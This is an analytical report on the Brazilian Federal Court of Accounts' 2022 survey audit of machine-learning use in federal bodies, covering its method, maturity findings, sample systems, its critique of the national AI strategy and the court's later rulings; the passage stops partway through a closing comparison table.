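# The Brazilian Federal Court of Accounts' 2022 survey audit of artificial intelligence in the federal administration

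## What the audit was and how it was carried out

In 2021 the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), Brazil's federal audit court, surveyed the use of artificial intelligence in the federal administration. Sefti, the court's department for auditing information technology, carried out the work, and the court's ministers decided the case on 25 May 2022 in Acórdão (ruling) 1139/2022-Plenário. Of the 263 bodies that answered the questionnaire, 28% reported that they already used AI, but Sefti judged that none had made it a routine part of every process. Sefti also reviewed the national AI strategy, which the science ministry published while the survey was in progress, and found no measurable objectives in it.

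### The court and its survey audits

The TCU examines how federal bodies spend public money and carry out policy, and it helps Congress oversee them. It does not hear ordinary lawsuits. Hildebrand (2021), writing about the court's own AI projects, calls it the body responsible for auditing federal public policies. When the TCU assessed the governance of federal bodies in the same year, again by having them grade themselves, it did so partly to inform Congress about how those bodies were run.

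The court studied AI through a *levantamento*, or survey audit, an exploratory exercise that maps a subject. The TCU's *Levantamento em uma página* (2021), a one-page guide for auditors, lists three possible purposes: getting to know the bodies the court oversees, identifying subjects and tools for later audits, and judging whether a specific audit would be feasible and worthwhile. Elsewhere the TCU describes it as a diagnosis of a subject's condition. It may not end in recommendations. Sefti followed the court's manual for such audits. Six weeks into the fieldwork, the court approved a revised version of the manual through the TCU's *Portaria-Segecex Nº 5, de 12 de abril de 2021* (2021), to bring it into line with a resolution from the year before.

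The TCU's published decision has three parts. The technical report sets out the method and findings of Sefti's auditors. Minister Aroldo Cedraz, the member of the court in charge of the case, wrote the rapporteur's opinion, which summarises the technical report and proposes a decision. The ruling contains the orders that the full court then adopted. Cedraz's summary differs from the technical report in places, so it matters which of the two a figure comes from.

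Sefti proposed the audit, and Cedraz authorised it on 10 February 2021. A team of five auditors did the fieldwork between 1 March and 10 September 2021, according to the cover page of the technical report (TCU, 2022). The TCU issued its decision on 25 May 2022. Its summary sheet, *Utilização de Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública Federal*, misprints the date as 25 February 2022. The opinion and the ruling both have the May date, and Cedraz mentions in his opinion a Senate commission that began work on 30 March.

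### The six questions

Sefti organised the audit around six questions:

1. What are the main AI technologies, and how could the federal administration benefit from them?
2. What is the current state of AI use in the federal administration?
3. Which obstacles and risks should managers consider when they introduce AI?
4. How far has the national AI strategy got, and what risks and opportunities does its implementation involve?
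5. Which methods can audit teams use to examine AI systems in the federal administration?
6. How can AI support the work of auditing?

A survey of users can answer the second question and part of the third. The last two concern the court's own work. One of the audit's aims, listed on the cover page of the technical report, was for TCU staff to acquire the skills to follow government projects that use AI.

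### Interviews, reading and a questionnaire

The team worked remotely throughout. It first drafted a planning matrix, a table of the audit's questions and how the auditors planned to answer them. Specialists reviewed the draft, suggested changes to the questions and identified prominent users of AI among Brazilian organisations. The team then interviewed public managers about what their systems did and which problems they addressed. It also interviewed experts from universities and private companies.

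The auditors based much of the remaining work on published sources. For the general account of AI, they relied on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a British government guide and a standard textbook on deep learning. For the fifth question, they summarised existing frameworks for auditing AI, including those of the US Government Accountability Office and the UK Information Commissioner's Office. To assess the national strategy, they used a separate self-assessment form, which the science ministry filled in. Information for this assessment was harder to obtain because the government had recreated the Ministry of Communications in 2020 and moved several of the officials who were drafting the strategy there.

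While planning the audit, the team found two recent surveys that partly overlapped with it. In September 2020 Transparência Brasil, a non-governmental organisation, had worked with the government's internal audit office, the science ministry and a web research centre to send a questionnaire to 319 bodies of the federal executive. The Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private university and research institution, had catalogued AI projects in the courts. Sefti therefore designed an electronic questionnaire to collect information that those two surveys lacked.

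The survey had four parts. The first was used to rate each body's maturity in its use of AI. The second covered how many staff knew the technology, what training they had received, and whether future recruitment would test for it. The third covered how the body developed or acquired its systems and what obstacles it faced. In the fourth part, which was optional, bodies described 36 individual systems in technical detail. These questions were closer to those of an ordinary audit. They included whether anyone had studied costs and benefits beforehand, checked the training data for bias, considered the data protection law, or planned to detect a decline in the model's performance after launch.

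Sefti sent the questionnaire to 293 bodies, and 263 of them, or 90%, answered by the deadline. That is a high rate for a survey of this length, probably partly because Sefti audits the bodies it surveyed. More than half of the bodies listed in the appendices to the technical report are educational institutions or courts. There are 104 universities, federal institutes and schools, and 60 courts, most of them regional electoral and labour courts. The rest include the ministries, regulators such as those for telecommunications and electricity, the central bank, the commands of the armed forces, the federal police, and state companies such as the oil producer Petrobras and the postal service.

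Sefti's technical report gives the audit's scope as all three branches of government. The questionnaire covered the executive and the judiciary well but hardly covered the legislature, since neither house of Congress is on the questionnaire's list of organizations. The team instead interviewed staff of the Chamber of Deputies about Ulisses, a set of machine-learning tools that classifies the chamber's documents and finds similar bills. The Supreme Federal Court and the Superior Court of Justice are also absent from the list.

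### Why the audit covered only machine learning

Sefti limited the audit to machine learning, which it defined, following the OECD, as techniques by which machines learn from historical data to make predictions about new situations without explicit instructions from a person. In rule-based systems, often called expert systems, people write the logic in advance. The auditors illustrate the difference with chess, whose rules a programmer can state completely, and face recognition. Nobody can state the rules by which people recognise a face, so a program has to extract the patterns from examples.

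Sefti excluded rule-based systems because it had been focusing its recent work, including an earlier audit on blockchain, on "emerging technologies". It did not think that rule-based systems counted as emerging, since they had been in use for decades.

Cedraz accepted that the choice was consistent with Sefti's strategy and had let the team go deeper into the techniques it did cover, but he objected to leaving out rule-based systems. He wrote that public bodies use many of them and that even simple ones can make an office considerably more efficient, citing Alice, the TCU's own program for checking public procurement. He concluded that the court would need a broader assessment in future, and the ministers ordered that later measurements of AI use include rule-based systems.

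Alice is an awkward example, because the technical appendices to the same decision describe it as using machine learning. The program began in 2014 at the federal internal audit office, and the TCU later developed its own version. Every day, Alice downloads new tender notices and checks them for signs of irregularity. It uses two standard algorithms that learn from labelled examples (a random forest and a naive Bayes classifier) to determine contract values and sort contracts by type. It originally found suspicious passages using text patterns that programmers wrote by hand. A companion module called Agata now lets auditors mark such passages themselves, and Alice trains new models on the marked passages.

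Alice is therefore only partly rule-based. Cedraz's objection still holds, since the audit did exclude plenty of purely rule-based software, but a single system can fall partly inside the audit's scope and partly outside it. Respondents with a program like Alice had to decide whether it counted, and they may not all have decided the same way or applied the restriction at all. According to Sefti, the opening question was whether the body already used solutions involving "AI technologies", which an official could easily take to include a chatbot with scripted answers.

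Sefti also stated that it did not consider solutions developed by private organisations. It probably meant that it had not studied how private companies use AI in their own business, because the results include federal bodies that used outsourced developers or bought finished products. A literal reading would exclude every system obtained in those ways. The technical report does not settle the point, which matters for anyone assessing how far the federal administration depended on commercial suppliers.

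### What the design can and cannot show

The questionnaire figures are all self-reported, and the technical report does not describe auditors checking the answers against contracts, code or running systems. This hardly matters for simple facts, such as whether an agency has a training plan. But whether its discussions of AI are still speculative, or whether senior managers sponsor its projects, are questions whose answers depend on who filled in the form. Respondents also knew that their auditor would read the answers, which could have led them to claim good practice or to be cautious about admitting risky projects, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. The case studies in the appendices are somewhat more reliable because the team questioned the people who had built the systems, though they too were describing their own work.

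The audit counted each body once, whatever its size, so Colégio Pedro II, a school in Rio de Janeiro, weighs as much in the percentages as the National Social Security Institute, which pays the country's pensions. The list also divides some parts of the state more finely than others. The state power company Eletrobras and its subsidiaries appear as seven bodies, and the regional electoral courts as 27, while the whole Federal Public Prosecutor's Office appears as one. The 28% is therefore a share of the organisations listed, and dividing up the state differently would have produced a different number. It does not measure what share of federal services, staff or spending AI touched.

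Thirty bodies did not answer in time. The list in the appendix does not show which ones, so readers cannot check whether they were mostly small bodies with nothing to report. The share of AI users among all 293 bodies would be about 25% if none of the 30 used AI and about 35% if all of them did, so users were a minority in either case. The optional part is a weaker basis for general statements because bodies chose whether to complete it and which systems to describe, and those with well-documented projects had less reason to skip it.

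The survey's date limits its use today more than any of this. Fieldwork ended over a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Sefti asked about language models, but as one of several techniques that a body might build into its own systems. The questionnaire covered "solutions" that an organisation develops or buys for a purpose, so it was poorly suited to recording an employee's use of a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters. The court did not yet have to regulate such use even in its own offices. The TCU's *Portaria-CGTI Nº 01, de 11 de julho de 2024* (2024), which approved a guide to generative AI for the court, came nearly three years after the fieldwork.

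Sefti expected the survey to provide, among other benefits, a baseline of AI use in 2021 against which the TCU could measure later change. Several of the survey's weaknesses matter less for that purpose. If the court asks the same bodies the same questions again, and they overstate or understate their AI use to about the same degree, the difference between the two surveys can be informative even if neither survey's figures are exact. The TCU also published the full questionnaire on its website, which makes the survey easier to repeat.

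The ministers decided to widen the scope to include rule-based systems, so a later survey with that scope will count more AI than the 2021 survey did, even if no agency has changed anything. To use the 2021 figures as a baseline, the court would have to keep counting machine learning separately and tell respondents more precisely what the term covers.

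## How much AI the audit found in federal bodies

According to Cedraz's opinion for the TCU, 28% of respondents (roughly 74 bodies) already used AI, 45% (118) answered "not yet" to the questionnaire's opening question, and 27% (71) had no plan to use it. He took "not yet" to suggest that a body intended to adopt AI. If so, almost three-quarters of the bodies either used AI or intended to. Sefti also assigned each body a maturity level, and by that measure AI adoption looked less advanced.

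### The maturity levels

Sefti adapted a five-level model that the consultancy Gartner published in March 2020. After analysing the survey answers, the auditors added a level 0.

| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 0 | The body does not use AI and does not plan to. |
| 1, planning | Conversations about AI are occasional and speculative. Only a small minority of staff have tried anything out. |
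| 2, experimentation | The body has its first proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works), possibly at the pilot stage. Staff may meet informally to share what they know. |
| 3, stabilisation | The first projects are in production. They have a sponsor in senior management, a dedicated budget and a centre of expertise. |
| 4, expansion | Every new digital project considers AI, somebody is accountable for each project, and the business units trust the techniques. |
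| 5, transformation | AI is a routine part of every process, and everyone who designs applications understands its strengths and risks. |

Sefti placed 100 bodies at level 0, 88 at level 1 and 75 at levels 2 to 4. None reached level 5.

Level 1 is called "planning", but a body can qualify for it without having a plan. Cedraz grouped levels 0 and 1 together as having low or no maturity. He described these 188 bodies as two-thirds of the total, though they are 71%, and wrote that they had not carried out a single proof of concept. That goes slightly beyond the definition of level 1, which includes bodies where a few employees have tested something.

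The two measures give different counts of bodies with no interest in AI. About 71 said that they had no plan to use it, yet Sefti put 100 at level 0 and described all of them as having no intention of using it. About 29 bodies must therefore have given a different answer to the opening question, almost certainly "not yet". The other totals fit this explanation. Subtracting those 29 from the roughly 118 "not yet" answers leaves 89, almost exactly the number at level 1, and the 74 or so users nearly match the 75 bodies at levels 2 to 4. This explanation is inferred from totals rather than individual answers, but it is hard to make the figures fit any other way.

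About a quarter of the bodies that answered "not yet" apparently had no intention of adopting AI. This is not very surprising, because "not yet" is an easy way to say no, especially to an auditor. Counting these bodies raises the share with no intention of using AI from 27% to 38%. Another third had only discussed it speculatively.

### Were 75 bodies "actively using" AI?

Near the end of his opinion, Cedraz states that at least 75 federal organisations were "actively using" AI solutions when the survey finished in September 2021. This is the number of bodies at levels 2 to 4, but "actively using" is too strong for the level 2 bodies that had only a proof of concept or a pilot.

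Answers to the opening question partly support Cedraz, since about as many bodies said they already used AI. (The two groups are probably not identical, because 75 of 263 would round to 29%.) But a body with a pilot could also reasonably have answered yes. The levels don't reliably show whether a system was in operation either. A body with a working system but no dedicated budget or centre of expertise meets only part of the definition of level 3, and Sefti's account of the model does not explain how the auditors graded such cases.

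The answers about the 36 individual systems are more direct. Sefti tabulated them in an appendix, and the regional labour court of Ceará hosts a copy with the TCU's notification of the ruling. Of the 36 systems, 21 were in production, 7 in development, 6 in trials with users and 2 in acceptance testing. Even among the projects that bodies chose to describe, about four in ten were not yet in regular use.

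"At least" is easier to defend, because the survey left out some organisations that certainly had AI systems, including the Chamber of Deputies and the TCU itself, whose chatbot Zello was answering questions from the public. The figure of 75 is best read as the number of surveyed bodies with some AI project under way. Cedraz used it to argue that the court urgently needed a method for auditing such systems, and that argument would not have changed much if somewhat fewer bodies had systems in operation.

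### The 44 tools and the other inventories

Cedraz also wrote, mistakenly, that Sefti's questionnaire had identified 44 tools, 36 for internal use and only 8 that served citizens directly. In the technical report that Cedraz was summarising, Sefti attributes the 44 tools to Transparência Brasil's 2020 survey. That organisation's *Recomendações de Governança* (Sakai, Galdino and Burg, 2020) lists 44 tools, 36 internal and 8 external, and the English edition, *Governance Recommendations* (Sakai, Galdino and Burg, 2021), has the same table. The Portuguese edition is dated February 2020, presumably a slip for 2021, since it describes a questionnaire sent in September 2020.

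The two surveys are even easier to confuse because both include the figure 36. Transparência Brasil counted 36 internal tools, while federal bodies described 36 solutions of all kinds to Sefti. Of Sefti's 36, 22 were internal to one institution, 9 were shared among specified bodies and 5 were open to the public.

The misattribution matters because the two surveys covered different organisations and different technology. Sakai and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the federal executive. They also requested information from seven legislative and judicial bodies, including both houses of Congress and the Supreme Federal Court, and searched government websites. Their count therefore includes institutions that Sefti's questionnaire did not reach, but they did not send requests to the regional courts, many of which Sefti surveyed.

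Unlike Sefti, they also did not limit themselves to machine learning. One of their examples is a chatbot that a university hospital in Maranhão used to screen patients for Covid-19. They describe it as following a predefined sequence of automated commands, which sounds like a rule-based system. They also apply the word "used" rather loosely, since another example, a program for grouping responses to the health regulator's public consultations, was still in development.

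Cedraz fairly describes the 8 external tools as the ones serving citizens, but some of the other 36 also affect citizens. Sakai and colleagues classify a tool largely by who operates it, so their internal group includes PalasNET, a federal police system that uses facial recognition and criminal profiling. They also classify 28 tools as making or supporting decisions: all 8 external tools and 20 internal ones. The civil society groups they consulted were most worried about these 20 internal tools, because officials use them when taking measures that affect people's rights.

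The TCU's appendix has two identically worded rows for systems whose decisions await human approval or modification, one with 6 solutions and one with 15. Either Sefti split one answer over two rows and the total is 21, or one of the labels is wrong and some of these systems had a different degree of autonomy. The first explanation seems more likely, because the appendix also splits the trials with users over two nearly identical rows.

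The third inventory is the Fundação Getulio Vargas study of the courts. According to Cedraz, it found 63 projects, of which 29 were in development, 7 in testing and 27 in operation. About half came from state courts, which are not part of the federal administration, so perhaps 30 belonged to federal courts. Adding these to the other counts would risk double counting, since a system at the Superior Labour Court, for instance, falls within the scope of all three inventories.

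### Techniques

Sefti also counted how many solutions used each technique. The column heading in the TCU's table is for "implemented" solutions, but according to the accompanying text, the figures include systems in development and proofs of concept.

| Technique | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Traditional supervised learning, such as regression and decision trees | 59 |
| Advanced language processing, such as language models | 32 |
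| Unsupervised learning, such as grouping similar items | 32 |
| Deep neural networks | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 |
| Graph-based algorithms | 8 |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 4 |
| Automated selection of models (AutoML) | 4 |
| Other | 2 |

One system can use several techniques, so the rows' total of 187 is not the number of systems. For example, the National Treasury uses PropLegis to find bills in Congress that concern it. PropLegis identifies topics with unsupervised methods, then classifies the bills with a combination of traditional algorithms and neural networks, so it could appear in at least three rows.

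If Sefti counted each system at most once in each row of the table, there were at least 59 systems at some stage of development or use. This is another reason to doubt that the questionnaire found only 44 tools, although some of the 59 were not yet in use.

Traditional supervised learning methods learn from examples with known answers, and most were decades old by 2021. They need less data and computing power than deep networks, and their results are often easier to explain, so their lead is unsurprising for small public projects.

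The count of 15 solutions with reinforcement learning is harder to believe. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. None of the ten cases that Sefti studied in detail worked this way. Several let users correct the program's mistakes and then trained it further on the corrections, a different technique called active learning. Some respondents may have confused the two.

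### Where bodies used AI

The courts were ahead of every other area in using AI. They handle huge numbers of documents, many of which involve questions that judges have already answered, and most of their AI systems process language. Sefti also found many systems in internal administration and in auditing and inspection, where risk-prediction models were common.

The courts' lead is partly due to their making up about a fifth of the bodies surveyed. They can also share AI tools at low cost because many of them use the same electronic case system. Gemini, which groups similar cases so that one adviser can deal with them together, came out of a labour courts' programming competition in 2019. Four regional courts and the labour courts' national council developed it, and it is now a module of the shared case system that every regional labour court can use. A single tool can therefore add many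 bodies to the count of AI users, which is another reason to distinguish the number of bodies using AI from the number of tools.

Most of the systems improved internal work and did not provide services directly to the public. The public could use 5 of the 36 solutions described to Sefti (14%) and 8 of the 44 in Transparência Brasil's catalogue (18%). Sefti thought the focus on internal work was consistent with the shrinking federal workforce, which had made it necessary to streamline processes, but saw room for more services aimed at citizens.

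### Three systems

Sefti presented its ten cases as examples of solutions already implemented, but at least two, including the last of the three below, were not yet in full operation.

**Bem-Te-Vi** helps the Superior Labour Court manage its backlog. According to the TCU's case study, each minister's office had about 11,000 pending cases and decided about 1,000 a month. The developers collected some 50 million documents from the labour courts and used them to train a language model. The model represents words as lists of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The developers then combined this model with each office's decisions from the previous two years.

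The result is a set of four predictions for each of the 24 offices:

- whether the office will reject the appeal for lack of "transcendence", meaning that it raises nothing important enough for the court to hear;
- whether the office will admit the appeal and grant it;
- whether one minister or a panel will decide it;
- which adviser has the most experience with the subject.

Staff can filter the backlog by these predictions and set the minimum confidence level for them. Two full-time employees and one part-time employee built the system, and the first version took two years.

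The training data also limit Bem-Te-Vi. It learns how an office has decided, not whether those decisions were right. This is harmless when the tool sends a case to a suitable adviser, but less so if staff begin to treat a predicted rejection as a reason to reject. Sakai and colleagues warn that the tool could affect access to justice if it automated judgments that people ought to make.

**Águia** belongs to Aneel, the electricity regulator, which has to check whether companies are building power plants on schedule. In 2019 Aneel launched a web application that let inspectors view satellite images of construction sites. In 2020 it began automating inspections of solar plants. A specialist marked areas on free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, and the team trained a neural network to do the same on new images.

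The network classifies each part of an image as original vegetation, bare soil or installed panels. A change from vegetation to soil indicates that work has begun, and the appearance of panels shows that the plant is being built. Each pixel covers ten metres, which is too coarse to show single panels but fine enough to show a large solar plant. Inspectors still make the decisions. The system was in production after a team of four had worked on it for about a year and a half.

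**Mimir** cleans up research data for Capes, the federal agency responsible for postgraduate education. Universities and funding bodies record the same researcher, student or publication in different ways, so combining their databases creates duplicates. Mimir compares the entries using several measures of similarity, such as how many letters must change to turn one name into another, and averages the scores. When a match is doubtful, a person can resolve it, and the program learns from the answer.

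Capes began the project in October 2019. At the time of the audit, the system was in acceptance testing and its neural network was still in development. The agency's statisticians had compared its results with those of a commercial product and found the accuracy similar. They used certain trusted databases as the standard for correct answers, but had not fully settled on that standard.

### What the bodies said they had gained

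Respondents said that AI automated repetitive work, reduced time and costs, and let them use staff better. They also mentioned more reliable and transparent processes, faster replies, more preventive action and more uniform procedures. The TCU's technical report summarises these answers without saying how much time or money was saved.

Few bodies could calculate such amounts. Only 8 of the 36 solutions described had been through a financial feasibility study or cost-benefit analysis. Without an estimate of what a task cost before, a body can report that the task has become faster, but it can hardly show by how much or whether the saving covered the cost of the system.

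The case studies contain slightly better evidence. The Superior Labour Court found a high correlation between use of Bem-Te-Vi and the productivity of its offices, but better-organised offices may have adopted it sooner. Gemini's developers observed higher productivity in the offices that used it, but acknowledged that nobody had consolidated the benefits. The federal regional court for São Paulo and Mato Grosso do Sul made the most concrete claim. It credited Sigma, a program that suggests standard paragraphs for judicial documents, with clearing the whole backlog of tax cases in its president's office. The TCU did not report how large that backlog was or what else changed in the meantime.

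Inmetro, the national metrology institute, came closest to a proper measurement. It was testing a system that looks for missing or duplicated photographs from inspections of vehicles carrying dangerous goods. The developers reported 98% accuracy in detecting irregularities. Accuracy can be high because most inspections are in order, so the F1 score is more informative. It combines the share of the system's alerts that are correct with the share of real irregularities that it finds, and here it was 0.80 out of 1. The team inferred savings from these figures, although they measure only how well the model detects irregularities, not how much money or labour it saves. The potential gain was still clear, because human reviewers had been covering only 0.1% of the irregularities.

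To indicate the possible savings, Sefti and Cedraz both cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that automation could save the US federal government between 96.7 million and 1.2 billion working hours a year. The upper figure is more than twelve times the lower, and neither is based on Brazilian data.

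## The national AI strategy, the court's ruling and what followed

Sefti's fourth question was about the national AI strategy, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA). The science ministry issued it by ordinance on 6 April 2021, five weeks into the fieldwork. The ministry had hired a consultancy to study the likely social and economic effects of AI, looked at strategies in Brazil and abroad, and run a public consultation that drew more than a thousand contributions. It based the EBIA on the OECD's five principles for responsible AI.

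The strategy has six objectives:

1. to help draw up ethical principles for developing and using AI;
2. to promote sustained investment in research and development;
3. to remove barriers to innovation;
4. to train professionals;
5. to encourage Brazilian AI innovation internationally;
6. to promote cooperation between public bodies, companies and research centres.

The ministry also listed 73 "strategic actions" and organised the document around nine themes, among them digital skills, use in government and public security.

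### How the auditors judged the strategy

A second ordinance, which amended the first later in 2021, describes the EBIA as a public policy. The auditors therefore judged it by the court's general framework for public policies, which has seven blocks: diagnosing the problem, comparing alternatives, designing the policy, setting up its governance, budgeting, operating and monitoring it, and evaluating the results. The EBIA was too new to have had its full effects, so they applied only the first four. They still considered monitoring, because the fourth block includes deciding how the government will monitor the policy.

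Besides using the ministry's self-assessment, the auditors compared the text of the strategy with federal rules and official guidance on policy-making. Because they were assessing a written plan, they could identify what the ministry had left out but could hardly tell whether officials were carrying out the actions well.

### The five findings

According to the TCU's technical report, the EBIA's objectives were relevant but not specific, measurable, achievable or limited in time, so they met only one of the five "SMART" criteria, a common checklist for objectives. The auditors wrote that in practice the objectives were closer to guidelines. The ministry had also not stated which objective each action served, which made it hard to check whether the actions matched the objectives. The auditors pointed out that the government was able to write measurable objectives, since its digital government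 strategy for 2020 to 2022 called for AI features in at least 12 federal services by 2022.

The second finding was that the EBIA had no baseline, indicators or targets. It contained figures that could have served as a baseline, such as Brazil's 66th place in the 2019 Global Innovation Index and its 224 postgraduate programmes in digital technologies in 2016. But the ministry had not chosen any of them to measure progress, and few of the 73 actions had a clear quantity or a final year.

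To show what was missing, the auditors rewrote one action. The original was to set up technology training programmes for teachers and educators. Their version was to set up three distance-learning programmes, in statistics, data science and AI, for at least 2,000 teachers and educators by 2023. Anyone could check in 2024 whether the ministry had done that. But the rewrite only partly fixes the problem, because its target covers only what the government delivers. The ministry could train 2,000 teachers without changing anything in a classroom, and the auditors themselves insisted that a policy should state its objectives as results.

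The third finding concerns that gap between activity and result. The auditors expected a "logic model", which traces how resources and activities lead to products, then to results and wider impacts. For teacher training, the chain might run from courses, to teachers who can teach data science, to school-leavers with those skills. The EBIA had no explicit logic model. The ministry also had not used a method to identify the problems it wanted to solve, so the auditors could not tell whether the data it had collected were adequate. They described these failings as formal.

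The last two findings were that the ministry had not formally established a governance structure or a system for monitoring and evaluation. The EBIA did not specify who would decide, coordinate or supervise, and it had no end date. The ministry replied that it would create both through internal rules. This was a fair point about timing, since the ordinance had assigned the ministry to create governance bodies and the strategy was only months old. The auditors accepted that the rules were coming but held that a federal decree on governance required both to be formally established. They cited Germany, which published a progress report and update two years after its 2018 strategy.

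The auditors recorded the causes of all five findings as "not identified". They could describe the gaps, but not whether these came from haste, the transfer of officials to another ministry or a deliberate choice to keep the strategy general. Of the five findings, Cedraz highlighted only the first three in his opinion, so readers who rely on his summary will miss the criticism of governance.

### Was the strategy "unachievable"?

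*Brazil’s national AI strategy is unachievable, government study finds* (Global Government Forum, 2022) made the findings sound more dramatic. The headline has some basis, because the auditors wrote that the objectives were not "realistic (achievable)". But that criterion concerns whether a target is realistic in its context, and the EBIA had no targets to test. The auditors objected that nobody would be able to tell when Brazil had removed barriers to innovation, for example, not that it lacked the money or staff to do so.

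The outlet also reported that the flaws compromised the strategy's implementation. Cedraz wrote much the same, but the auditors had written only that the flaws *could* compromise it.

The article also describes the survey imprecisely. It puts most federal bodies at maturity level 0, although it gives the correct share, 38%, a few paragraphs earlier. It reports that about 8% of bodies had implemented AI projects, a figure missing from Cedraz's opinion. That would be roughly 21 bodies, presumably those at level 3 or above, far fewer than the 75 that Cedraz described as "actively using" AI.

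### Why the court made no recommendations

After each finding, the auditors noted that they would make no recommendations, because article 13 of TCU Resolution 315/2020 and the court's manual forbid them in survey audits. Cedraz gave the same reason in his opinion.

The ban affected the form of the auditors' criticism more than its content. They wrote repeatedly what the ministry should have done, and proposed sending it the report so that it could act if it saw fit. The ministry therefore received detailed advice, but no formal recommendation whose implementation the court could later check.

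### What the ruling ordered

Sefti's auditors proposed closing the case once the court had distributed the report. Cedraz wanted to continue the work, and the other ministers agreed. The headnote of the published decision still ends with the word for closing a case, evidently left over from the auditors' proposal. The ruling has six items.

| Item | Decision | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Send the decision and the technical report to the science ministry, the science committees of both houses of Congress and the bodies listed in the appendix | The court's staff; the recipients need not do anything |
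| 9.2 | Lift the secrecy of the case file | The court |
| 9.3 | Allow Sefti to publish the consolidated results | Nobody, since it is a permission |
| 9.4 | Convert the case into a follow-up process with three tasks | The court |
| 9.5 | Instruct Sefti to write a guide for public managers who introduce AI or contract AI services | Sefti |
| 9.6 | Return the case to Sefti for the next stage | Sefti |

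A follow-up process (*acompanhamento*) is a continuing audit. The three tasks under item 9.4 were:

- to assess periodically how mature federal bodies were in their use of AI (9.4.1);
- to develop, validate and apply the court's own method for auditing AI systems (9.4.2);
- to evaluate the implementation of the EBIA and point out any measures needed to make it effective (9.4.3).

The order to include rule-based systems applies to both of the first two tasks.

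No item of the ruling requires an agency outside the court to act. The conversion still offered a way around the ban. Cedraz wrote that he was leaving out recommendations "at this moment", and he expected the follow-up process to propose adjustments to the strategy. The ministers set no deadlines for the tasks, a fault the auditors had also found in the EBIA.

Cedraz's opinion contains a more detailed plan than the ruling. He wanted the court to test its audit method in a pilot audit of one AI system. It would then use a new survey to help identify the most important or critical systems in the federal government and the courts, and run a coordinated set of audits of them. He proposed the managers' guide because he feared that officials would be too cautious. He wrote that their worries about risk had long held back cloud computing and agile software development in the public sector, and he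 thought that clear guidelines would protect managers who took the initiative and encourage the reluctant ones.

### The 2024 ruling on the AI bills

The third task led to Acórdão 616/2024-Plenário, which the court adopted on 3 April 2024, again with Cedraz as rapporteur. The TCU's auditors wrote that the work derived from item 9.4.3, but they examined how bills before Congress might affect the EBIA instead of carrying out the evaluation that the item describes. They put off examining the five findings of the earlier audit and the implementation of the EBIA's actions until a later stage.

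The EBIA slowed down in 2023 because of the change of government. At a meeting on 30 October 2023, the science ministry said that its monitoring report for 2022 was still unfinished, and it had not released a work plan for 2023. The ministry had evidently started some monitoring since the first audit, but it was running late. It also planned to revise the strategy, possibly merging the two themes on skills and adding cybersecurity.

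The auditors focused mainly on two bills. The Chamber of Deputies had passed PL 21/2020 in September 2021. It sets out general principles and leaves much of the detail to sector regulators. PL 2338/2023 began as a draft by a Senate commission of jurists. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans those with excessive risk. It also gives people rights, such as the right to an explanation of a system's decision, and provides for a central authority to enforce the law.

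The auditors identified nine risks that disproportionate regulation would pose to the strategy:

1. dependence on imported technology;
2. barriers to start-ups and smaller companies;
3. less competitive Brazilian exports;
4. monopoly or oligopoly;
5. difficulty in keeping AI specialists in the country;
6. definitions so broad that they cover unrelated or trivial software;
7. copyright rules that prevent the development of AI;
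8. less capacity for innovation in business and government;
9. obstacles to the digitisation of public services.

On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the auditors found only about five Portuguese text-generation models by Brazilian developers, who had trained almost all of them on hardware abroad. They reasoned that if the law made development in Brazil much more expensive, companies would train their models elsewhere or buy foreign ones. Strict regulation could therefore leave the country with less power over the AI it used. This is plausible, but it is a forecast based on documents and interviews. How likely it is depends on how much the rules would cost and whether they would also apply to imported systems.

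The auditors concluded that PL 21/2020, as passed by the Chamber, fitted the EBIA's objectives better than PL 2338/2023. They acknowledged that PL 21/2020 depended heavily on later regulations to give its principles any effect, and that PL 2338/2023 had the advantage of concrete measures. But they thought the general obligations and centralised approach of PL 2338/2023 would be slow to adapt as the technology changed. They also objected to putting the new regulator in charge of the EBIA, because the same body would then both promote and regulate AI.

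The EBIA was a weak standard for comparing the bills. Two years earlier, the court's auditors had found its objectives too vague to guide action, so one could argue that almost any bill fit them. Five of the six objectives concern investment, innovation, skills or cooperation, and the other concerns ethical principles. When the auditors listed the objectives that each of the first five risks might affect, they included those five at least once but never the one on ethical principles. PL 2338/2023 might have compared better with the other bills if judged against that objective.

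Cedraz endorsed the auditors' analysis in full. The ministers told the court's staff to hold a seminar on AI regulation, sent the report to committees of Congress and the ministries concerned, and closed the case. They made no recommendation to the science ministry, although this case, unlike the 2022 one, was not a survey audit. The court had by then attached the 2022 case to the new one, so closing the new case seems to have ended the follow-up process too. The postponed review of implementation would presumably need another case.

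### The survey, the audit method and the managers' guide

There is less evidence of work on the other tasks. No evidence has been found that the court has repeated the maturity survey or developed its own AI audit method. The 2021 baseline therefore still has no second measurement for comparison.

*Boletim Informativo nº 26* (2025) reports a narrower survey by AUDIN-MPU, the internal audit office of the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office. AUDIN-MPU asked the institution's own units about their use of AI, their handling of risk and their training. The units' maturity varied widely, and AUDIN-MPU concluded that audits of AI governance would be feasible. The result is not comparable with the 28% of 2021, because Sefti had counted the whole institution as one body, but it suggests that a single maturity level can hide large differences within an organisation of that size.

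The guide that the ministers ordered in 2022 was meant for managers throughout the public sector who were deciding how to build or buy AI systems. It is separate from the guide to generative AI that the TCU approved in July 2024 for its own staff, interns and contractors. The 2024 guide advises them, for example, to enter confidential information only into approved tools, such as the in-house ChatTCU, and to review whatever a tool produces. Its reference list includes the 2022 audit but no earlier guide by the court for managers, which is weak evidence that Sefti had not published one by then.

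### The later plan and the AI bill

The government has since added a second policy document, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA). It includes about R$23 billion of planned investment between 2024 and 2028, from public funds, credit and private companies. The money is for areas such as computing infrastructure, research, modernising public services and using AI in business.

The Senate's science committee assessed the strategy and the plan together, using official documents and public hearings (Senado Federal, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). Its rapporteur was Marcos Pontes, who had been science minister when the ministry issued the EBIA. The committee's work addresses many of the same issues as the court's five findings.

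| Finding of the 2022 audit | The committee's assessment in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Objectives not specific, measurable, achievable or time-bound | The PBIA has a central objective, but both documents still lack quantified targets with explicit deadlines. |
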